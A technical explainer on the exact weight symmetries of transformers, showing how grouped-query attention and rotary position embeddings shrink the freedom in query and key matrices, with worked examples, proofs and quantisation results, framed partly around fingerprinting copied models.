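# How RoPE, LayerNorm and gated MLPs limit the exact weight symmetries of transformers

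## What is an exact weight symmetry of a transformer?

An exact weight symmetry of a neural network is a change to its weights, the numbers it learned in training, that leaves its output the same for every possible input. Some of these changes only reorder the weights, while others replace every entry of a large matrix with a seemingly unrelated number. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current large language models, have many such symmetries. Which ones a particular transformer has depends on details such as how it encodes word order, which its designers chose for other reasons.

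Exact symmetries matter for tracing where a model came from. Someone who has copied a model can use them to make the copy's weights look new, and comparing two sets of weights requires knowing which differences have no effect on what the model computes. Much of the mathematics was developed for other purposes, such as compressing models to fewer bits or building networks that take another network's weights as input.

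### The parts of a transformer layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a vector to each. That vector is the start of the residual stream: one vector per token, which every layer reads from and adds to. In most recent models a layer has two blocks. An attention block moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. Each block takes a normalised copy of the residual stream as its input and adds its result to the stream itself:

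$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{norm}(x)), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{norm}(x)).$$

Normalisation rescales each vector to a standard size. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates and then divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates. Both usually then multiply each coordinate by a learned factor called the gain.

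Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. Write $x_i$ for the normalised vector of token $i$, as a column. A head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$, each with $d$ coordinates, where $d$ is the head dimension. The score of token $j$ for token $i$ is $k_j^\top q_i / \sqrt{d}$. A function named softmax exponentiates the scores for token $i$ and divides by their total, which gives positive attention weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then adds

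$$W_O \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

to the residual stream of token $i$. Here $W_O$ is the head's own block of columns in the layer's output matrix, and the layer's output is the sum over heads.

A plain MLP computes $W_{\text{down}} f(W_{\text{up}} x)$, where $f$ acts on each entry separately. A neuron is one row of $W_{\text{up}}$ together with the matching column of $W_{\text{down}}$. Many newer models use a gated MLP, which computes $W_{\text{down}}(f(W_{\text{gate}} x) \odot W_{\text{up}} x)$, where $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. In SwiGLU, $f$ is SiLU, defined as $f(z) = z \, \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$. $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$, $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ are reading matrices because they take the residual stream as input, and $W_O$ and $W_{\text{down}}$ are writing matrices because their output goes back into the stream.

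For concrete numbers, take an example model with the shape of Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives it 32 layers, a residual stream of width 4,096, 32 query heads that share 8 key-value heads, and 14,336 MLP neurons per layer with SwiGLU. The head dimension is 4,096 / 32 = 128. The example model has no bias terms, and each layer holds these matrices:

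| Matrix | Rows × columns | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| $W_Q$ | 4,096 × 4,096 | 128 rows for each of 32 query heads |
| $W_K$ | 1,024 × 4,096 | 128 rows for each of 8 key heads |
| $W_V$ | 1,024 × 4,096 | 128 rows for each of 8 value heads |
| $W_O$ | 4,096 × 4,096 | 128 columns for each of 32 query heads |
| $W_{\text{gate}}$, $W_{\text{up}}$ | 14,336 × 4,096 each | one row per neuron |
| $W_{\text{down}}$ | 4,096 × 14,336 | one column per neuron |

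Llama 3 also has rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. RoPE removes most of the freedom in $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The extent of this loss is easiest to see by comparison with attention without RoPE, so the example model omits RoPE for now.

### Symmetries and groups

Write $\theta$ for all the weights of a network and $f(\theta, x)$ for its output on input $x$. A transformation $T$ of the weights is an exact symmetry if

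$$f(T\theta, x) = f(\theta, x) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and every } x.$$

The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) treats this as the strictest of several notions of symmetry. Looser notions preserve only the training loss, or preserve the output only on some of the data. The equation also assumes exact arithmetic; on a real computer, rounding adds a small error.

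The oldest example concerns the neurons of an MLP. Exchange two rows of $W_{\text{up}}$ and the same two columns of $W_{\text{down}}$, and the output stays as it was, because the MLP adds up its neurons' contributions and the order of a sum does not matter. In matrix form, with $P$ a permutation matrix (one that only reorders coordinates), the change is $W_{\text{up}} \to P W_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{down}} \to W_{\text{down}} P^{-1}$. Since $f$ acts on each entry alone, $f(Pz) = P f(z)$, and so

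$$W_{\text{down}} P^{-1} f(P W_{\text{up}} x) = W_{\text{down}} P^{-1} P f(W_{\text{up}} x) = W_{\text{down}} f(W_{\text{up}} x).$$

Reordering the neurons of a gated MLP requires permuting the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ in the same way. Zhao and colleagues trace this permutation symmetry to work by Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. One layer of the example model has 14,336 neurons, which can be ordered in 14,336! ways, a number with more than 53,000 digits.

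The argument requires $f(Pz) = P f(z)$, which fails for most matrices $P$. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If two neurons have inputs 1 and −1, adding their outputs gives 1 + 0 = 1, but adding their inputs first gives ReLU(0) = 0. A matrix that mixes neurons therefore cannot be moved past the ReLU, and nothing after the ReLU can undo the mixing. The same test applies throughout a transformer. A change to one matrix leaves the model's output the same if it can be moved past every operation between that matrix and the next one, where its inverse cancels it.

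The exact symmetries of a network form a group, which is a set of transformations that includes the identity (the transformation that changes nothing), the inverse of every member, and the combination of any two members. Permutations of $n$ things form the group $S_n$, invertible $n$-by-$n$ matrices form $GL(n)$, and the orthogonal matrices among them (rotations and reflections) form $O(n)$. $S_n$ is finite, while $GL(n)$ and $O(n)$ are continuous. The dimension of a continuous group is the number of independent real numbers needed to specify a member near a given one. It is $n^2$ for $GL(n)$ and $n(n-1)/2$ for $O(n)$, or 16,384 and 8,128 when $n = 128$.

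An obfuscator rewrites weights to hide a model's origin, and a verifier compares weights to find it. Applying an exact symmetry takes only some matrix multiplications, with no data or training, and the disguised model is exactly as good as the original because it is the same function. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025), which presents a method for fingerprinting language models, describes a forensic setting in which a customizer obtains a model, perhaps from an open release or a leak, and may transform its weights. A verifier then gets temporary access to the weights of both the original and the suspect, without knowing what the customizer did. *FNF* (2026), a paper on another fingerprinting method, lists permuting and rescaling among the changes that get past direct weight comparison. A verifier who subtracts one matrix from the other and finds a large difference can conclude very little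 until the comparison allows for every symmetry the architecture has. Another exact symmetry can always undo the one the obfuscator applied, because every element of the symmetry group has an inverse.

### What is free in attention without rotary embeddings

Between the query and key matrices of a head there is nothing for a change to travel through. The score is

$$k_j^\top q_i = x_j^\top W_K^\top W_Q\, x_i$$

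(leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d}$), so the two matrices matter only through their product $W_K^\top W_Q$. Pick any invertible $d$-by-$d$ matrix $A$, and replace $W_Q$ by $A W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $A^{-\top} W_K$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse. Then

$$(A^{-\top} W_K)^\top (A W_Q) = W_K^\top A^{-1} A W_Q = W_K^\top W_Q,$$

and every score is the same as before. With two coordinates one can check it by hand. Let $q = (1, 2)$ and $k = (3, 1)$, whose product is 3 + 2 = 5, and let

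$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new query is $(4, 2)$, the new key is $(1.5, -0.5)$, and their product is 6 − 1 = 5.

This freedom covers reordering a head's 128 coordinates, scaling some up in the queries and down in the keys, rotating them all, and any combination of these. A rotation alone can make the old and new $W_Q$ look about as dissimilar as two unrelated matrices. If $A$ is a random rotation in 128 dimensions, the cosine similarity between the old and new $W_Q$ averages zero, and it typically differs from zero by only about 0.01 if the head's rows are roughly orthogonal and of similar length.

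In *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, Morrow (2026) treats the same fact as a count of wasted parameters. A query matrix and a key matrix with $d$ rows and $E$ columns hold $2dE$ numbers, of which $d^2$ have no effect of their own. For a single head with the example model's dimensions, this is 16,384 out of 1,048,576, or one in 64. In the paper's extreme case, the inputs have width one, so $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are each a column of $d$ numbers, and they affect the scores only through their inner product. The wasted share is $d/(2E)$, so it shrinks when a layer of fixed width is split into more, smaller heads.

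Biases, where a model has them, add a little more freedom. The query bias has to change by $A$ and the key bias by $A^{-\top}$, along with their matrices. But in a model without rotary embeddings, the key bias has no effect, as Morrow shows. It adds $b_K^\top q_i$ to the score of every token $j$, and softmax gives the same weights when all scores shift by the same amount. An obfuscator could therefore replace the key bias with any vector. The value bias contributes only the fixed vector $W_O b_V$, because the attention weights sum to one, so it can be absorbed into the output bias.

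Values and outputs have the same freedom as queries and keys, for a slightly different reason. Something does lie between $W_V$ and $W_O$, the weighted sum over tokens, but the attention weights are plain numbers and a matrix passes through them:

$$W_O B^{-1} \sum_j a_{ij}\, B W_V x_j = W_O \sum_j a_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

for any invertible $d$-by-$d$ matrix $B$. (The output gates in some newer models act between the two matrices and would spoil this.) The identity has peaceful uses. van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues (2026), in *FPTQuant*, use it to prepare language models for storage in four-bit numbers: they train a matrix $B$ for each value head so that the values contain fewer extreme entries, and then multiply $B$ and its inverse into the weights, where they cost nothing at run time. By their account the trick works for all standard attention layers.

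Finally, the heads themselves can change places. The layer adds up their outputs, so swapping all four matrices of one head with those of another changes nothing. For a layer with $h$ separate heads, these symmetries together form the group

$$S_h \times (GL(d) \times GL(d))^h,$$

a permutation of the heads plus one $A$ and one $B$ for each.

*SELF* (Zhang et al.) lists multiplication by arbitrary invertible matrices $A$ and $B$ as the "linear mapping attack". Its formula for attention contains no position encoding, but the Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models in its experiments use RoPE, so most choices of $A$ would break them.

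### Why nothing else is possible for generic weights

A list of symmetries is of limited use to a verifier if it may be incomplete. If two attention layers compute the same function and no $A$, $B$ and reordering turn one into the other, then either the list is missing something or the weights are special in some way. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, settled this for attention without biases or rotary embeddings. They proved that two sets of weights that define the same multi-head attention function always differ by one invertible matrix per head for queries and keys, one per head for values and outputs, and a permutation of heads. The theorem has these conditions:

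- The head dimension is at most the width of the residual stream.
- In every head, the products $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $W_O W_V$ have the highest rank the head dimension permits. In the example model that is 128.
- No two heads in a layer have the same query-key product.
- The two layers give the same output for all inputs of all lengths, not just for some sample of text.

The proof relies on the independence of heads. Tran and colleagues show that if a sum of heads with pairwise different query-key products is zero on every input, then each head's value-output product is zero. If two layers compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a sum of heads that is zero on every input. Each head of the first layer must therefore have a partner in the second with the same query-key product and the same value-output product. By standard linear algebra, two pairs of $d$-row matrices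 with the same rank-$d$ product differ by an invertible matrix and its inverse. That matrix is $A$ for the queries and keys, and $B$ for the values and outputs.

Why heads cannot imitate each other is easier to see from a construction in Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*. They feed an attention layer one token $q + u$ followed by $m$ copies of a token $q$, and observe a single number computed from the output at the last position. Write $W$ for a head's query-key product divided by $\sqrt{d}$. The odd token's score exceeds that of each copy by $u^\top W q$. After exponentiation it counts for $r = \exp(u^\top W q)$ copies, so its attention weight is $r/(m + r)$. Compared with an input of $q$ alone, the head's contribution changes by

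$$\frac{c\, r}{m + r},$$

where $c$ depends only on $u$ and on the head's values and outputs. Different query-key products give different $r$ for almost any choice of $u$ and $q$, and curves with different $r$ have different shapes as $m$ grows. Take $c = 1$ for two heads with $r = 1$ and $r = 3$. At $m = 1$ they contribute 0.5 and 0.75; at $m = 9$ they contribute 0.1 and 0.25. The second is one and a half times the first, and later two and a half times, so no fixed multiple of one head can stand in for the other.

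Kim and Kim turned this into an algorithm. Using only outputs and exact arithmetic, it recovers each head's query-key product and matching value vector, up to the order of the heads. For $H$ heads and inputs of width $d$, it takes $4Hd^2 - 2H + 1$ queries, none longer than $2H + 1$ tokens. They also show that two layers must have the same heads if they agree on all three-token inputs, a much weaker condition than agreement at every length. These results apply to an isolated attention layer that accepts any real vectors as tokens, so they don't provide a method for reading the weights of a deployed chatbot. They show that the layer's function determines the products but not the individual matrices.

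The other conditions are needed too. If two heads have the same query-key product, they always produce the same attention weights, so their value-output products affect the residual stream only through their sum. An obfuscator could then move part of one head's product into the other's, as long as neither exceeds the rank its head dimension permits. The rank condition fails when, for example, one row of a head's $W_Q$ is zero. The matching row of $W_K$ is then multiplied by zero in every score, so it can take any values. If a head's $W_V$ is zero, its query and key matrices can take any values.

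Papers usually set these exceptions aside by assuming that the weights are generic, meaning that they avoid a negligible set of special cases. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) uses a strong version of "negligible", in which the special weights are the points where some analytic function, not zero everywhere, equals zero. Such a set has lower dimension than the space of all weights, like a curve in a plane. For two heads of the example model to have equal query-key products, hundreds of thousands of numbers would have to coincide exactly. Tran and colleagues argue that practical models satisfy their conditions because training starts from random weights. This is reasonable for a model straight out of ordinary training, but less safe for one that someone has edited afterwards, since pruning a head to zero or duplicating a head produces exactly these special cases.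 A verifier can check the conditions, because ranks and duplicate products are easy to compute from the weights. A failure of the conditions can only add symmetries, so the ones in the list remain valid.

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, reached the same group by a different proof, under similar conditions on rank and on how freely inputs can vary each head's attention. They count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters. Twelve layers of twelve heads with dimension 64 would give 12 × 12 × 2 × 64², or 1,179,648. They also tested weight changes on pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Changes inside the group preserved the outputs to machine precision, and changes outside it caused large errors. This is good evidence that the listed symmetries work in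 real models. The errors show only that the particular changes they tried outside the group fail, so the claim that no other symmetries exist depends on the proofs.

The theorem of Tran and colleagues covers one attention layer alone. For a full block with an MLP and normalisation, they list symmetries that hold but do not prove that the list is complete.

Older transformers mark word order by adding a fixed vector $p_i$ to the token at position $i$. In the original design, the coordinates of $p_i$ are sines and cosines of the position. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that these sinusoidal encodings do not change the symmetries. Attention receives $x_i + p_i$ instead of $x_i$, but adding a fixed vector is reversible, so as the $x_i$ run through all possible inputs, the $x_i + p_i$ do too. Two layers therefore agree on every shifted sequence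 if and only if they agree on every sequence. The same argument holds for position vectors learned in training, as in GPT-2.

### How grouped-query attention ties heads together

So far every head has had its own four matrices. In the example model, however, each group of four query heads shares one key head and one value head, so the 32 query heads use only 8 key heads and 8 value heads. This is called grouped-query attention, and its main advantage is that the model keeps fewer keys and values in memory when it runs.

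Sharing costs symmetry. Suppose the obfuscator multiplies the query matrices of the four heads in a group by $A_1, \ldots, A_4$. Each head needs its keys multiplied by the inverse transpose of its own matrix, but there is only one key matrix to multiply. All four must therefore be the same matrix. For query head $h$ in group $g$, what remains is

$$W_Q^{(h)} \to A_g W_Q^{(h)}, \qquad W_K^{(g)} \to A_g^{-\top} W_K^{(g)},$$

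with one free matrix per group. Morrow derives this rule, and van Breugel and colleagues apply it in practice by repeating the same transform across the query heads that share a key head. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026), a paper on training methods, contains the corresponding lemma for the case where $A_g$ is a rotation.

The completeness theorem also holds for grouped-query attention. Copying each shared key and value matrix four times turns grouped-query attention into ordinary attention with 32 heads, whose query-key products are still distinct for generic weights because the query matrices differ. By the theorem, two such layers with the same function differ by one $A$ and one $B$ per head and a reordering of the heads. Heads that share a key matrix of full rank must have the same $A$, and heads that share a value matrix of full rank must have the same $B$. The reordering cannot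 split a group, because if heads from two groups ended up with a common key matrix, the two original key matrices would have to span the same 128-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional space, which generic matrices do not.

The eight groups can therefore change places as wholes, and the four query heads can change places within each group. This gives $8! \times (4!)^8$ arrangements, about $4 \times 10^{15}$, compared with about $3 \times 10^{35}$ for 32 independent heads. An obfuscator needs only one good arrangement, so the smaller number hardly matters for that purpose.

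The continuous part is where most of the disguise comes from. Without RoPE, the queries and keys of one layer in the example model have

$$8 \times 128^2 = 131{,}072$$

dimensions of freedom, against 524,288 if each of the 32 query heads had its own keys. Morrow gets the same 131,072 for the much larger Llama 2 70B, which also has 8 key-value heads of dimension 128; there the count without sharing would be 1,048,576. Measured against the 21 million numbers in the layer's $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the freedom is small, about 0.6 per cent. It still suffices to change every one of those numbers, since each matrix $A_g$ acts on all the query and key rows of its group at once.

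Values and outputs have the same kind of symmetry, $W_V^{(g)} \to B_g W_V^{(g)}$ and $W_O^{(h)} \to W_O^{(h)} B_g^{-1}$ for each of the four heads $h$ in group $g$. These symmetries contribute another 131,072 dimensions per layer. RoPE does not restrict them, because it rotates only queries and keys.

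## What freedom do rotary embeddings leave in query and key weights?

Without rotary embeddings, a head's queries can be multiplied by any invertible matrix $A$ without changing the attention scores, because the inverse on the key side cancels it. RoPE inserts a rotation between the two that depends on the distance between the tokens, so the same $A$ has to cancel across all of these rotations. For a head dimension of 128, this reduces the freedom from the 16,384 dimensions of $GL(128)$ to 128.

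### How RoPE encodes position

Su and colleagues introduced RoPE with a model named RoFormer, and most open-weight language models now use it. It divides the $d$ coordinates of a head into $d/2$ rotary pairs and assigns each pair $p$ a frequency $\varphi_p$, which is an angle per position. The head computes its queries and keys as usual. Then, for a token at position $i$, RoPE turns pair $p$ by the angle $i\varphi_p$. If the pair's two coordinates are $(u, v)$, they become

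$$(u \cos i\varphi_p - v \sin i\varphi_p, \;\; u \sin i\varphi_p + v \cos i\varphi_p).$$

Write $R(i)$ for the $d$-by-$d$ matrix that does this to all pairs at once. It has a two-by-two rotation for each pair along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The score of token $j$ for token $i$ (again without the constant $\sqrt{d}$) is the inner product of the rotated query and the rotated key:

$$(R(i)\, q_i)^\top R(j)\, k_j = q_i^\top R(i)^\top R(j)\, k_j = q_i^\top R(j - i)\, k_j.$$

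The last step holds because rotating back by $i$ positions and forward by $j$ is the same as rotating by $j - i$. The score is therefore $q^\top R(n)\, k$, which depends on the positions only through the offset $n = j - i$. In a language model, where tokens attend only to themselves and to earlier tokens, $n$ is zero or negative.

In the original design, $\varphi_p = 10000^{-2(p-1)/d}$ radians per token. With $d = 128$, the fastest pair turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens to make a full turn. Llama 3 replaces 10,000 with 500,000, so its slowest pair takes about 2.6 million tokens. In both cases, the 64 frequencies are distinct and lie between zero and half a turn per token, and the limit on $A$ depends on both properties.

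Plain attention has a single product $W_K^\top W_Q$, while RoPE gives a separate product for every relative position $n$. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) therefore treats the whole family $W_Q^\top R(n) W_K$ as the quantity that matters. A change to the query and key weights leaves the attention scores unchanged if it preserves every member of this family.

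### One rotary pair by hand

For example, suppose a single pair turns by 90 degrees per position, with query $q = (1, 0)$ and key $k = (0, 1)$. If the key is at the query's own position, the pair contributes 0 to the score. One position back, the key has turned by −90 degrees to $(1, 0)$, and the contribution is 1. Three positions back, it has turned by −270 degrees, equivalent to 90 degrees, to $(-1, 0)$, and the contribution is −1.

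Suppose an obfuscator now stretches the key by $\mathrm{diag}(2, \tfrac12)$ and applies the inverse, $\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac12, 2)$, to the query. This change is a valid symmetry in plain attention. The table shows how it and two other such symmetries behave under RoPE.

| Change | New query | New key | n = 0 | n = −1 | n = −2 | n = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
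| Stretch | (1/2, 0) | (0, 1/2) | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |
| Reflection of the second axis | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rotation by 45° with scaling | (1, 1) | (−1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The stretch works at distance zero because each key coordinate is multiplied by the query coordinate scaled by the inverse factor. A quarter turn moves the key's second coordinate into first place, where it is multiplied by the query's first coordinate. The obfuscator has halved both, so their product changes from −1 to −1/4.

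The reflection $F$ fails for a different reason. It reverses the direction of rotation, so $F R(n) F = R(-n)$. The pair then contributes at distance $n$ what it used to contribute at distance $-n$. Scores at distance zero are unaffected.

The change in the last row preserves every score. It rotates both the query and the key by 45 degrees, multiplies the query by $\sqrt2$ and divides the key by $\sqrt2$. Plane rotations commute with each other, and scalars commute with every matrix, so the change commutes with RoPE's rotation and cancels in the dot product. Multiplying both $W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $R(5)$ is a special case. It amounts to counting positions from 5 instead of 0, which leaves the scores unchanged because positions affect them only through their differences.

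If we write a pair $(u, v)$ as the complex number $u + iv$, rotating and scaling the pair is multiplication by a nonzero complex number $z$. Multiplying the query pair by $z$ and the key pair by $1/\bar z$, where $\bar z$ is the complex conjugate of $z$, leaves the score unchanged.

### Why only rotation and scaling survive

With 64 pairs there might be other options, such as moving information from one pair to another and back again. To see that there are none, let the obfuscator multiply the queries by any matrix $A$ and the keys by any matrix $B$. For full-rank weights the scores stay the same only if

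$$A^\top R(n)\, B = R(n)$$

at every distance $n$. Distance zero would immediately give $A^\top B = I$, but it is an awkward case, because the only token at distance zero from a token is that token itself. Its score involves a single vector twice, so it doesn't test $q$ and $k$ independently. Two other distances do the job. Multiply the equation for $n = -2$ by the inverse of the equation for $n = -1$. $B$ drops out, leaving

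$$A^\top R(-1)\, A^{-\top} = R(-1).$$

So $A^\top$ commutes with $R(-1)$. It therefore commutes with the inverse, $R(1)$, and with all the other rotations, since they are powers of $R(1)$. Substituting this into the original equation gives $B = A^{-\top}$, as in plain attention. Transposing shows that $A$ commutes with the rotations too.

The matrices that commute with every member of a set form its commutant. Here the commutant is easy to find by combining the forward and backward rotations. For a single pair,

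$$R(1) + R(-1) = 2\cos\varphi_p \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R(1) - R(-1) = 2\sin\varphi_p \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Over the whole head, the sum is therefore a diagonal matrix with the entry $2\cos\varphi_p$ at both coordinates of pair $p$. A matrix that commutes with a diagonal matrix has a zero in row $i$, column $j$ whenever the $i$-th and $j$-th diagonal entries differ. The frequencies are distinct and lie between 0 and $\pi$, so their cosines differ, and $A$ cannot mix one pair with another.

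Within a pair, the difference of the rotations is a multiple of the quarter turn, and the multiple is not zero because $\sin\varphi_p$ isn't. The pair's block of $A$ therefore has to commute with the quarter turn. Writing out the product in both orders for a block with entries $a, c$ in the first row and $b, e$ in the second gives $e = a$ and $c = -b$, so the block is

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & -b \\ b & a \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a^2 + b^2 \neq 0.$$

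This is a rotation times a scale, or multiplication by the complex number with real part $a$ and imaginary part $b$. Each rotary pair has one such number and nothing else. (If some frequencies are equal or zero, the commutant is larger.)

An obfuscator therefore can't use even the simplest disguises. Reordering a head's 128 query and key coordinates doesn't change the output of plain attention, but it breaks a model with RoPE. Exchanging two pairs fails because they rotate at different speeds. Swapping the two coordinates within a pair, or flipping the sign of only one, is a reflection, which RoPE also rules out. Flipping both signs is allowed because it is a half turn.

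### Are there any other symmetries?

The derivation assumes that the obfuscator changes one head at a time, with one matrix for its queries and one for its keys. It does not rule out a change spread over several heads whose errors cancel in the sum. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran and colleagues ruled this out as well. Their Theorem 4.2 concerns two attention layers with RoPE that compute the same function. The layers then have the same number of heads, and three operations turn one into the other: a reordering of heads, one nonzero complex number per rotary pair in each head's queries and keys, and one invertible matrix per head for values and outputs. The conditions are these:

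- In every head, all four matrices have rank $d$, and $d$ is smaller than the width of the residual stream.
- In every head, $W_Q^\top R(n) W_K$ is not zero at any distance. At distance zero, its symmetric part must not be zero.
- No two heads in a layer have the same family of products.

The symmetric part of a matrix $M$ is $(M + M^\top)/2$. It matters here because a token's score for itself has the form $x^\top M x$, which depends only on the symmetric part of $M$. For full-rank weights, the second condition can fail only for this symmetric part, since every other product in the family has rank $d$. The third condition is weaker than the corresponding one for plain attention, because two heads may agree at some distances as long as they differ at one or more.

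As in the proof for plain attention, the difference of the two layers is a sum of heads that is zero on every input. Multiplying out the softmax denominators turns this into a sum of exponentials of polynomials in the token vectors. Two exponentials cannot cancel if their exponents differ by more than a constant. Tran and colleagues use this fact in a long combinatorial argument to conclude that every head has a partner in the other layer with the same family of products and the same value-output product. This part of the proof applies to any attention layer whose scores depend on the two tokens through one matrix per distance, including RoPE.

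What remains is to compare two heads with the same family. Each product is a sum of waves,

$$W_Q^\top R(n) W_K = \sum_p \left( \cos(n\varphi_p)\, C_p + \sin(n\varphi_p)\, S_p \right),$$

where $C_p$ is the product of pair $p$'s query and key rows, and $S_p$ is the same product with a quarter turn in between. Waves of different frequencies cannot imitate one another at all distances, so the two heads have the same $C_p$ and $S_p$ for every pair. Equal $C_p$ means that the rows of the two heads differ by some invertible two-by-two matrix. Equal $S_p$ forces this matrix to commute with the quarter turn, and so it is a rotation times a scale.

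The theorem covers attention without biases in which every query head has its own key head. The copying argument from plain attention extends it to grouped-query attention, where all query heads that share a key head must use the same complex numbers. The theorem also assumes that every token attends to every other, whereas a language model masks out later tokens. Masking is unlikely to create new symmetries, because the last token still attends to all the earlier ones, and two backward distances were enough to force $A$ to commute with the rotations.

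Wang and Wang state the matching result more generally. For rotary and other relative encodings, they find that the query-key symmetries of a head are the commutant of the position-dependent rotations. For standard RoPE, this is typically $GL(1, \mathbb{C})^{d/2}$, or one nonzero complex number per pair. Their experiments don't test this result because they use GPT-2, which has no RoPE, but the algebra behind the commutant is well established. Gokden (2026), in *Power Law Graph Attention*, describes it as classical linear algebra and uses it to find which fixed matrices can be inserted between an already rotated query and key so that the score still depends only on distance. These matrices form the same commutant if the frequencies meet a condition that standard RoPE satisfies.

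RoPE attention has fewer symmetries than plain attention with the same number of weights, so fewer of its weights are redundant and the set of functions it can represent has more dimensions. Tran and colleagues also conclude that this class of functions is strictly larger, and offer that as a reason for RoPE's popularity. This goes too far, because the class does not contain the functions of plain attention. A plain head gives two tokens the same score at any distance, but a RoPE score is a sum of waves with no zero frequency, so it can be the same at every distance only if it is always zero.

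### How much disguise is left?

Each complex number has two real parts, so a key head of dimension 128 has 64 × 2 = 128 dimensions of freedom, down from 16,384. With 8 key heads per layer in the example model, the count per layer is

$$8 \times 64 \times 2 = 1{,}024,$$

compared with 131,072 without RoPE. Morrow puts the reduction per head as $D^2$ to $D$, with $D$ the head dimension. Values and outputs still have their own 131,072 dimensions, so the continuous freedom of the whole attention layer falls by only about half, from 262,144 to 132,096.

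The smaller group, with 1,024 dimensions instead of 131,072, still lets an obfuscator defeat a direct comparison of query or key matrices just as well. Suppose the obfuscator rotates every pair by 90 degrees in both $W_Q$ and $W_K$. If the two rows of $W_Q$ that produce a pair are $r$ and $s$, the new rows are $-s$ and $r$. The cosine similarity between the old and new $W_Q$ is then zero, because $r \cdot (-s) + s \cdot r = 0$ for every pair, and the same holds for $W_K$.

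In plain attention, a verifier who has matched up two heads must still find an unknown 128-by-128 matrix. With RoPE, each rotary pair in one head can correspond only to the same-numbered pair in the other, and a single complex number relates them. The verifier can estimate it from the 8,192 weights in the pair's two rows of one query head. The matching algorithm of Tran and colleagues works pair by pair in this way.

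Measurements inside a head remain unreliable because the obfuscator can scale different pairs by different amounts. For example, the keys $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, -1, 0)$, which have two pairs each, are perpendicular. If the obfuscator multiplies the first pair by 3 in the keys and divides it by 3 in the queries, every attention score stays the same, but the keys become $(3, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(3, 0, -1, 0)$, with cosine similarity 8/10. Yao and colleagues apply this objection to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by deleting stored keys according to their cosine similarity, since two models with identical outputs could delete different tokens. A verifier who compares models by the angles between their keys has the same problem.

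### What FPTQuant does with the remaining freedom

van Breugel and colleagues put these rotations and scales to practical use in FPTQuant, much as they use a matrix $B$ for each value head. The aim is again to have fewer extreme entries before rounding. They choose one scaled rotation per rotary pair of each key head and multiply it into $W_Q$ and $W_K$. They first train these transforms to make the merged weights less extreme, and then train the rounded model to match the outputs of the original.

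Their Theorem 3.1, which says that attention scores stay the same, mistakenly allows any matrix in $O(2)$ for each pair. This includes reflections, which reverse the pair as in the table above. The proof in their appendix writes each block as a rotation times a scale, and a remark after it notes that reflections do not commute with rotations. Replacing $O(2)$ with the rotations and requiring nonzero scales makes the theorem correct. The error probably did not affect the experiments, because gradient training moves an orthogonal matrix continuously and no continuous path in $O(2)$ leads from a rotation to a reflection.

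Earlier work on quantisation made a more consequential mistake. According to van Breugel and colleagues, OmniQuant claimed that a separate scale for each query and key coordinate can be merged into the weights, and OSTQuant also proposed a scaling step before RoPE. Neither preserves the function of a model with RoPE unless both coordinates of a pair get the same factor, for the same reason that the $\mathrm{diag}(2, \tfrac12)$ stretch fails.

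One of their experiments suggests how much the lost freedom matters. They rounded only the weights, queries and keys of several Llama models and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower means better prediction. They compared their transform with those of SpinQuant and FlatQuant, which act after RoPE. There, nothing lies between the query and the key, so a matrix that mixes all 128 coordinates cancels, but the model must do an extra multiplication whenever it runs.

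| Queries and keys in 4 bits | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No transform | 7.11 | 5.86 |
| FPTQuant, merged before RoPE | 6.92 | 5.83 |
| SpinQuant, applied after RoPE | 6.63 | 5.69 |
| FlatQuant, applied after RoPE | 6.62 | 5.68 |

With 4 bits for queries and keys, the pairwise transform achieves about two fifths of the improvement that FlatQuant's full matrix does on Llama 3 8B, and about a sixth on Llama 2 7B. With 8 bits, all the methods, including the one with no transform, are within about 0.01 of each other on both models. The paper attributes the gap at 4 bits to the lack of mixing, since a scaled rotation can spread an extreme value across the two coordinates of a pair but not across all 128.

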